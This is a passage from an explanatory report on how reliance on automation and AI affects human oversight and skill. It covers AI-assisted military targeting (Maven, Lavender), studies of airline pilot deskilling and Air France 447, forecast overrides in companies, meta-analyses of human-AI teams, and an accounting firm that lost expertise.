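Other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the risk to civilians, with or without AI.

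The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. It also reports no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is a fair criticism of people who claim that it did, such as the Palantir spokesperson who told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that AI increased harm, since looser rules might have raised the toll even further without Maven.

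To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, or find a comparable country that changed its rules without adopting the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses when it has used AI, and it may not know. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that the US military may keep no record of AI use in individual strikes. Keeping one would take little effort, and without it the military cannot test its claim that Maven makes strikes more accurate.

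The early computer vision models were unreliable in some places. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven supplied the target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat later told NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is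 true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander, who had only moments to decide in the middle of a raid, misjudged what it was doing there.

### Review times for Israel's Lavender system

No published figure shows how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab site. Dividing the first day of the war by its 1,000 targets would not give the review time, because many people worked on the list at once and began before the strikes. There is a figure for Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine. One said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and handled dozens a day.

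The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 50 targets a day, an officer would spend about 17 minutes on review and approve around five targets the system had marked wrongly. More time would have helped only if he had used it to look for different evidence, since confirming that someone is male does not show whether he is a militant.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Its description of the rules could be accurate even if, as Abraham's sources say, some officers under pressure to approve more targets spent 20 seconds on a case.

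In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference were considering whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. According to The Intercept, target identification systems such as Maven would fall outside the treaty. By then the US deputy defence secretary had told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a permanent programme for use across the military.

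## Airline pilots and the loss of manual and planning skills

Researchers have tested airline pilots for loss of skill, but nobody has yet tested the battle managers in DASH for it. Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and a simulator can record their flying in detail. They seem to retain their manual flying skills better than their ability to follow a flight's progress and diagnose faults, and these mental tasks are closer to what other planners do.

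### The work that automation took over

Some cockpit automation does the manual work of flying. A flight director calculates the control movements needed to keep the aircraft on course, the autopilot makes them, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight management computer does much of the mental work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe how pilots enter a whole route before departure, with its courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks where the aircraft is and turns it towards each new waypoint. Another system monitors the instruments and engines, alerts pilots to failures and often recommends a response.

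Pilots are still supposed to check the computer's calculations. For example, when it works out where to begin the descent, the crew should make a rough estimate of its own.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, credits these systems with improving safety, making workload easier to manage and allowing more precise flying in its 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. The alert gives no figures, and automation's share of the improvement would be hard to isolate because engines, weather radar and training improved over the same decades. It also warns that pilots who use the systems continuously may become slower to recover an aircraft from trouble.

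### Boeing 747 pilots without their computers

Casner and colleagues tested 16 US airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 and had an average of about 17,800 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) in a full simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The 16 pilots flew by hand fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 5 of 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes with the autopilot on, 16 with it off, and 13 with the flight director off as well. The researchers found no significant differences between these conditions, although only two of the pilots ever practised with both aids off. After an abandoned landing, partial automation seemed to make flying harder. Pilots who steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on strayed from their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32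 when they did everything themselves.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. None of them still practised this. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude on the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

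Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. The computer normally does that for them and shows the result on a map.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified a fault, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator drifted, 15 noticed a problem but only nine diagnosed it. Oversight therefore requires diagnosing a fault as well as noticing it, because a person who cannot find the cause may keep following the faulty instrument.

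Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot show how much skill they had lost. The navigation task may also have been harder than the hand-flying. A real co-pilot would point out mistakes, but the co-pilot in the experiment was working with the researchers and had instructions not to. Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure a change in skill in a 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their model. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand control lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

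The 747 pilots were still flying, and watching the computer navigate could have kept them in practice. To find out whether they were following it, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight. The correlation fits that explanation, but it may also reflect that some people are less attentive with or without a computer.

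### Recent practice and accurate flying

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, asked what distinguishes pilots who still fly well by hand. He had 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline fly a simulator with one engine shut down, in a crosswind, and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Cloud hid the runway, so each pilot also had to abandon the landing and climb away.

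A pilot's total flying hours were unrelated to any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). The number of hand-flown approaches that month ranged from zero to ten and averaged three. Hours spent in older, less automated aircraft earlier in a career had no significant relation to how accurately pilots followed the approach, although they did affect how pilots moved the controls.

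Ebbatson made more than 70 comparisons between pilots' manual flying skill and their recent practice, and 12 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so the link is probably real, though some of the 12 are likely due to chance. Practice may not be the cause, however, because pilots partly choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

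Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) largely avoids this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. A European airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, so they were not just confident volunteers. Short-haul pilots on the Airbus A320 had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, while long-haul pilots on the larger A340 had made two to four. All flew a manual approach to Munich in a simulator.

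The long-haul pilots flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. Long-haul captains are usually older and further from flight school than short-haul first officers, but the sample also included short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, so the researchers could separate rank from type of operation. Type of operation was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying hours or years since flight school. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot* and acknowledged as a limitation that the two groups flew different aircraft. Airbus designed the two models to handle alike, but some of the difference in accuracy could still come from the aircraft.

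In an earlier paper from the same research group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical sideways deviation from the approach path was two and a half times that of the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a licence. The difference in the number of failures could be due to chance (a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07), but the difference in average accuracy is much clearer.

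These results are compatible with the finding that the 747 pilots' hand control was mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet from the assigned altitude, whereas the Airbus experiments measured every small deviation. Pilots can become less precise long before they lose control of the aircraft, but the loss of precision still matters if a quarter of long-haul captains miss the licence standard.

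Pilots can't reliably judge how much manual skill they have left. They may notice a decline but underestimate it. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, Gillen's pilots had rated their skills more highly than their flying justified.

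### Flight planning by slide rule

*Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz's thesis at Iowa State University, tested planning, which is closer to a dispatcher's or stock planner's job than flying an approach by hand. Volz first interviewed six people with flying experience, including professional pilots and instructors. They thought calculation and estimation were the planning skills most likely to fade. Pilots who have done many calculations by hand know roughly what the answers should be, so they notice when a program's answer looks wrong.

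Volz then taught 59 students, none of whom had planned a flight before, to use the E6-B, a circular slide rule for flight calculations. She trained them until they answered every question in a practice test correctly. They came back for five sessions, two weeks apart, and each time answered six questions about headings, speeds, distances and fuel. She assigned them at random to three groups. Forty-six students completed all five sessions.

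Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it and another used a program on a tablet that did the same calculations. A mixed group alternated between the slide rule and the tablet, so it used the slide rule every four weeks.

| Method in the middle sessions | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Change in percentage points |
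|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Mixed | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| Program | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

Students who had used the program lost twice as many points as those who had kept using the slide rule, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). They also found the last session harder than the first, while the other groups reported no significant change in workload. The groups did not differ reliably in how long they took.

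The result is suggestive, but the doubled loss makes the effect look more secure than it is. Each session had six questions, so 20 percentage points is little more than one question. Seven of those points arise because the program group happened to start with a higher score. The final scores differ by only 13 points, and chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small.

The experiment also had no group that stayed away for eight weeks, so it cannot show that using the program damaged the students' skill more than doing nothing would have. It suggests that using the program was a poor substitute for practice, which matters because a planner who works with software every day may feel fully in practice.

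It is unclear how far the result applies to professionals. The students had only just learned the method, and the slide-rule group's score also fell between the first two sessions before levelling off, so much of the loss may be ordinary forgetting of something half-learned. A pilot with thousands of hours might forget more slowly, but may also rely on a program for years instead of weeks. The students also received no feedback after each session, whereas a pilot who miscalculates fuel will probably discover the error.

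The students calculated the figures for a flight that somebody else had laid out. They did not choose a route or decide what to do about a storm, the parts of planning that a computer's proposal affected in the 1994 flight-planning experiment. Volz's results are therefore evidence about whether a planner can still check the program's arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about whether she could still come up with a good alternative.

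### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what happened over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

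The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

Much of what BEA found is closer to a failure to acquire skill than to a loss of it, though the accident is a common example of deskilling. The two co-pilots had learned about stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for the A320. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots expected the warning and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude the margin before a stall is much smaller, and airline pilots did not fly by hand there. BEA also wrote that training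 practices limited pilots' ability both to acquire and to maintain basic flying skills, so it did not rule out some loss, but it could not measure how skilled these two pilots had once been.

The pilots were also confused about the state of the aircraft. The two co-pilots realised that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this with the emergency procedure for it, and none of the many messages on their screen named the failure. The flight director's guidance bars kept disappearing and reappearing, which made them look trustworthy when they returned, and they may have directed the pilot to do the opposite of what the stall required. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was still stalled, and later came on and off repeatedly.

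A well-practised crew would have faced the same displays. BEA studied earlier incidents in which airspeed readings failed and found that those crews also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. It concluded that another crew could well fail to react to the first warning, as this one had.

Casner and colleagues gave their 747 pilots a similar failure by blocking all the airspeed sensors. Fifteen of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose when it first went off, but only five added power. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem. They had an advantage over the Air France crew, because people in a simulator experiment half expect something to break.

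Better manual flying alone would probably not have saved flight 447. The crew also had to work out within seconds which readings to believe, after hours in which the automation had given them no reason to question any. This is an extreme case of the out-of-the-loop problem. Planners at a desk usually have more time to work out what has gone wrong, but a battle manager whose software fails during a fight might not.

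### From hand-flying to managing the flight path

The FAA issued an alert in January 2013 after an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. It also encouraged them to write policies that gave every pilot opportunities to do so when workload was low and the aircraft was below or above the high-altitude band where planes fly with reduced vertical spacing.

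That restriction is sensible with passengers on board. But flight 447 was cruising inside that band, so practice of this kind would not have prepared its crew to hand-fly at that height. They would have needed simulator training, but the BEA noted that simulators cannot easily reproduce the shock of an unexpected failure, since trainees more or less know what is coming.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) takes a broader approach, covering how the aircraft's path and energy are planned, controlled and checked, whether a person or a computer is steering. Under the guidance, each pilot should know the current and intended path at all times and be fully capable of flying it by hand. Airlines should identify opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights and train pilots to monitor the path and manage the automation. The guidance also warns that a policy only about using automation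 can shift responsibility for the path onto the machine.

The 747 pilots struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was going, so the guidance's emphasis on that skill fits the evidence better than a focus on hand-flying alone would. The guidance came long after an FAA team identified weaknesses in how crews managed automation in 1996. The FAA lists it as active, but it is advisory, so an airline can meet the underlying training rules in other ways.

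### Does scheduled practice work?

The evidence for scheduled practice comes mainly from comparing pilots who already had more practice with pilots who had less. None of these studies randomly assigned some pilots to fly more approaches by hand and then compared their skills with those of other pilots. The comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots comes closest to random assignment, because schedules rather than personal preference determined how many landings they flew. But it measured how accurately pilots held a path, not how well they navigated or diagnosed faults.

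Volz's experiment did assign practice at random. The students who used the slide rule every two weeks held their score roughly level after the initial drop, which supports frequent practice. The mixed group lost 36 points, almost as many as the program group, yet its final score was only three points below that of the slide-rule group. Its loss was not statistically different from either group's, so the experiment does not show whether practice every four weeks is enough.

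Many long-haul pilots would get even less than that. Ebbatson's 737 pilots averaged 25 flights and three manual approaches in a month. If each pilot handled the controls on half of the flights, about one approach in four was manual. The long-haul first officers in the Airbus study made only 2.4 landings a month, so the same habit would give them

0.24 × 2.4 ≈ 0.6 manual approaches a month,

or one every seven or eight weeks. Encouraging them to switch off the autopilot more often can't help much when they land so seldom. *Flying the Needles* accordingly recommends extra training for long-haul crews, or schedules that mix long and short flights.

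What pilots practise also matters. About two-thirds of the 747 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, which meant steering by hand while following a computer's guidance. Casner and colleagues think this probably does not maintain pilots' instrument-scanning skills. Seven of the 16 had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, yet they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. They recommend that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on ordinary computers, and monitor the automation more closely, but they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

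Practising on real flights is also risky. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not selected the right mode on the flight computer, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend and they were slightly too high. They switched the flight director off and carried on, but the pilot could not steady the approach, and the tail struck the runway. The investigators named his inadequate manual flying as a significant factor. Some pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a catch-22, because they risked straying outside the limits if they flew by hand and losing the skill if they didn't.

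Pilots still face that dilemma. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because their airline's flight data monitoring might flag their deviations. It also cites an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after the autopilot disconnected on approach. Pilots will probably practise little if their airline encourages practice but then questions them about small errors. An airline could test whether manual practice helps by randomly assigning some pilots a monthly quota of manual approaches, then using the same monitoring data to compare their flying with their colleagues' a year later.

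## Company planners and accountants who rely on software

Research on pilots gives employers a reason to leave people some of the work so that they stay in practice. But research on companies that forecast demand and order stock has found that planners often make a program's figures worse by changing them, which is a reason to leave the figures to the program. Companies can measure the effect of these changes unusually well because they record what the program recommended, what the planner changed and what customers then bought.

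### Adjusted demand forecasts

A manufacturer with several hundred products can't study each one every month, so a program forecasts sales from past figures. People from sales, marketing, production and logistics then meet to change the forecasts they disagree with, for example because a promotion is coming. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined these changes in four companies. They found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering one, and attributed this to optimism.

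An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts from makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, and from one retailer. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of actual sales, for only the forecasts that planners changed.

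| | Program's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast made it much more accurate at both the retailer and the manufacturers. Raising one doubled the retailer's average error, and half of the retailer's increases should have been decreases. The manufacturers' increases were less harmful than their average error suggests, because a minority of very large mistakes raised that average. The median error on those forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%.

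Larger changes were more often in the right direction. When Fildes and colleagues divided the changes at the median size, 74% of the manufacturers' larger increases were right, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. The retailer's figures were 61% and 36%, so its smaller increases did worse than chance. The researchers assume that planners make big changes only when they have reliable information. Small changes may often be reactions to patterns that don't exist. Earlier laboratory experiments found that forecasters see trends in random variation, and in one experiment people kept adjusting even though the screen showed that it was costing them money.

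The percentages exaggerate the difference between raising and lowering forecasts. A forecast of 200 for a product that sells 100 counts as a 100% error, while a forecast of 100 for a product that sells 200 counts as only 50%. Recorded sales can also make a lowered forecast look right when it was wrong, because a shop that orders too little can't sell more than it stocked. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why half of the retailer's increases went the wrong way.

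The software also forecast poorly. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate than either the program or the planners. Some planners may have noticed that the program was poor and tried to correct its errors rather than add market knowledge.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found a similar pattern in later data. They pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. It is hard to justify all those meetings for that result, unless the products that benefit are the ones that matter most.

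### Two experiments at parts retailers

A more accurate forecast is useful to a company only if it leads to better decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured profit directly at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from stores, but its merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it. For each product, the retailer followed the software in some randomly chosen stores and let the merchants decide in the rest.

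The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%, but the effect depended on the product's age. Merchants lost money by keeping products whose sales were level or declining, and made money by keeping those whose sales were still growing. A program that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, whereas a merchant may know which car models are about to reach the age when they need repairs.

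A second experiment had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that merchants at a spare-parts chain raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the system alone. These merchants changed the demand forecast, and the algorithm then calculated how much stock to hold. In the 2020 experiment, merchants overruled the software's final decision, and only on products it had marked for removal. Either difference could explain the different results. Correcting an input seems safer, because the merchant adds her knowledge of demand and the program still calculates the stock.

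Most of the gain came from the products that already earned the most. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by their gross margin in the previous year. About two-thirds of the extra profit came from the top tenth and 97% from the top fifth. Further down the ranking, the merchants' changes mostly made no clear difference to profit, and they reduced it for some low-earning products. If the merchants had reviewed only the top three-tenths, the gain would have been about 7% larger, for less than a third of the work. Instead, they changed the forecasts for about four in five established products.

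Growing products again benefited most, although they made up only 3% of the range. Both experiments therefore support inviting overrides on new and valuable products and discouraging them on others.

Companies also keep the override to guard against rare but serious software errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that nobody was supervising. One listed a textbook at $23 million, and another priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. An experiment with ordinary stock decisions would probably miss failures this rare. A company that abolished overrides to gain 5.77% would need another way to stop them, though spotting such obvious pricing errors takes much less skill than improving a sales forecast.

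### When a change adds information

An override helps when the person knows something the program doesn't, and does harm when she reacts to noise. Kesavan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let *e* be the program's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let *a* be the amount the planner adds. The new error is *e* + *a*, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

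Var(*e* + *a*) = Var(*e*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*e*, *a*).

The second term is positive whenever the planner's changes vary, so adjusting adds scatter. The covariance is negative if she tends to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. Her changes reduce the scatter only if the covariance is below −½ Var(*a*). The merchants in the 2025 experiment met this condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

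Fildes and Goodwin say a large error in the previous forecast is one thing that prompts planners to adjust the next one. If that error was due to chance, it doesn't help predict next month's error. The covariance between the adjustment and the error it is meant to correct is then zero, so the adjustment only adds scatter.

A planner can have real knowledge and still make the forecasts worse. Suppose the program is always wrong by 10 units, too high as often as too low, and she moves every forecast by 10. A change in the right direction removes the error, while one in the wrong direction increases it to 20. The average squared error is 100 without her and 400 × (1 − *p*) with her, where *p* is the share of changes in the right direction. She therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce it.

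A planner who makes smaller changes doesn't need to be right as often. If she moves each forecast by 5 units, she needs to be right only 62.5% of the time. If she is right 55% of the time, as the manufacturers were on their smaller increases, she should move each forecast by less than 2 units. If she is right 36% of the time, no change would help unless she moved the forecast in the opposite direction from the one she had chosen.

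### Comparing the pair with the better partner

Researchers have asked the same question about many kinds of work besides forecasting. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper compares these results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

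People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about the outcomes in these experiments would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for two tasks with different results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the earlier calculation about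 the dispatcher, who should usually defer to a better program unless she can tell when she is right and the program is wrong.

Comparing the human-AI pair with the better partner working alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever partner was lucky in that experiment, and a company often doesn't know in advance which one is better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task from the start, too few to show whether that works better.

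Most of those experiments used systems that are now outdated. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone.

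Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in the update, which supports a suggestion the researchers made in 2024. The update gave less support to their other suggestion, about people who outperform the AI. These people clearly gained from AI in the older experiments but showed no broad gain in the newer ones. The researchers also caution that they cannot separate the effect of one feature from the effects of others that tend to occur with it.

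Better models alone have evidently not made a person and an AI working together outperform the stronger of the two. As models improve, the AI will more often be the stronger one, and the case for letting it decide alone will grow. However, Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their estimates do not cover skill retention. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short for participants to lose their skills.

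### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how skills eroded over several years at an accounting firm in northern Europe, using invented names. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies, including their fixed assets (things a company uses for years, such as buildings, machines and cars).

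Fixed assets are difficult because the accounts and the tax return can spread their cost differently. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year for ten years in its accounts, while the tax rules allow it to deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years it has written off €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750 in the tax return. Somebody must record the difference of €23,750 and keep adjusting it until it disappears. Old mistakes are hard to trace when there are hundreds of assets bought at different times. The law gave little practical guidance, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

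In 2008 the firm bought a program that did nearly all of this work. Accountants entered the purchase prices and depreciation methods, and the program produced a report laid out like the tax form. It reflected changes in the law, explained its calculations on request, and suggested answers to questions from the tax office. It reportedly made no mistakes.

In 2015 the managers moved everything to one general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old program. Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. The old program had done this automatically, and some accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to reconstruct the figures, and one accountant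 said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

The accountants then relearned the work. They studied old client files in the abandoned program, tried to reconstruct its calculations from spreadsheets, and read the tax rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By the middle of 2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

### How reliance and complacency fed each other

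Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a set of feedback loops that start from the burden of a tedious and difficult task. An accountant can reduce that burden by doing the work attentively until practice makes it easier, which takes years, or by handing it to the program, which brings relief at once.

The quick solution undermines the slow one. Because the program works, the accountant becomes complacent and assumes all is well without checking. She stops following how it reaches its figures, stops keeping up with the tax rules, and sends its reports on without examining them. One accountant told the researchers, "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself." As her skill declines, doing the work by hand becomes harder, which gives her more reason to rely on the program.

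The managers contributed to a second feedback loop. The program reduced errors and freed staff for other work, which improved the firm's performance, so managers saw no reason to worry about skills. They had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others, but they only encouraged the others to attend the internal training and never tested their knowledge. One accountant remembered losing interest during the training because the program already handled the material. Without pressure from managers, the accountants had even less reason to pay attention. The one who had kept up their knowledge left soon after the firm dropped the program, taking much of the remaining expertise with them.

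While the program ran, its users didn't notice the skills they had lost because they didn't need them. A mistake or an awkward question from the tax office would usually have alerted them, but the program prevented most of the mistakes and supplied answers to the questions. One accountant recalled copying its suggested replies straight into her own. The explanation function could have kept people informed, but it seems to have reassured them that they could look things up later, which they rarely did.

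The head of the unit, who knew the subject well herself, found out only afterwards. When she asked where certain figures in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the program's report.

### What one firm can establish

The case shows that skilled office workers can lose the ability to do a task they are legally responsible for, and that a firm can fail to notice for years. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers came across the problem by accident while studying automation more generally, and few companies would volunteer such a story. Hundreds of other firms could have had the same problem, or could have dropped a program and managed well without it.

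The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom only four had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants in 2008, so the only evidence of how much skill they lost is what they remembered years later. Two of them had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points. Their problem was partly that they had never acquired some skills, which the researchers count as a form of erosion.

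The loops are an interpretation that fits the interviews. Other professional accountants told the researchers that the model made sense, but this shows only that it is plausible. A simpler explanation would cover part of what happened. The managers replaced a program without finding out everything it did, and then lost their main expert on it. Even well-practised accountants might have missed a step in a handover like that, although they would probably have found the mistake sooner and corrected it without consultants.

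### Good decisions now and competence later

The override studies measured how merchants' decisions affected profits while the software was running, whereas the accountants' trouble began after their software was gone. Both findings could be true of the same office, where following the program could give the best results every year but leave the staff unable to manage without it.

A company that learns that its planners' overrides reduce profit may stop them from overriding the software, which would take away some of the practice that kept them competent. Lost skill can also be the cause of poor overrides. The experiments at the parts retailers cannot show whether it was, because they did not test how well the merchants forecast on their own or how that had changed over the years.

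The risk of handing a task to software depends on where people get the knowledge they need, and is greatest when they learn to check the task by doing it. A merchant hears about a new product from suppliers and customers, and she can still talk to them when she uses a forecasting program. The accountants learned the rules by doing the calculations that the program took over. Similarly, the airline pilots could still steer well but had trouble following the flight once the computer stopped doing it for them.

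According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still thought the program was highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency. He may be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved work could easily outweigh a year or two of painful relearning. But during those seven years, the accountants were sending out reports that some of them could not have checked. The firm was safe only because the program happened to be reliable, and a mistake in its tax rules would have gone to every client at once.

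Companies could keep people in practice without letting them make decisions worse. A planner could forecast a random sample of products before seeing the program's figures, and the company could score both forecasts but use the program's to order stock. The scores would also show which products she knows something about. An accountant with 40 clients could work out one client's assets by hand each year and compare the result with the program's report. This would take up about a fortieth of the time the program saves. If one year she couldn't do it, her manager would learn that she had lost the skill, which this firm learned from the tax office.

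## Doctors who screen with AI: colonoscopy and mammography

The accountants' loss of skill came to light only when their program was gone. Researchers can measure such a loss much better in doctors who use AI to look for early signs of cancer, because hospitals record what these doctors find with and without the software.

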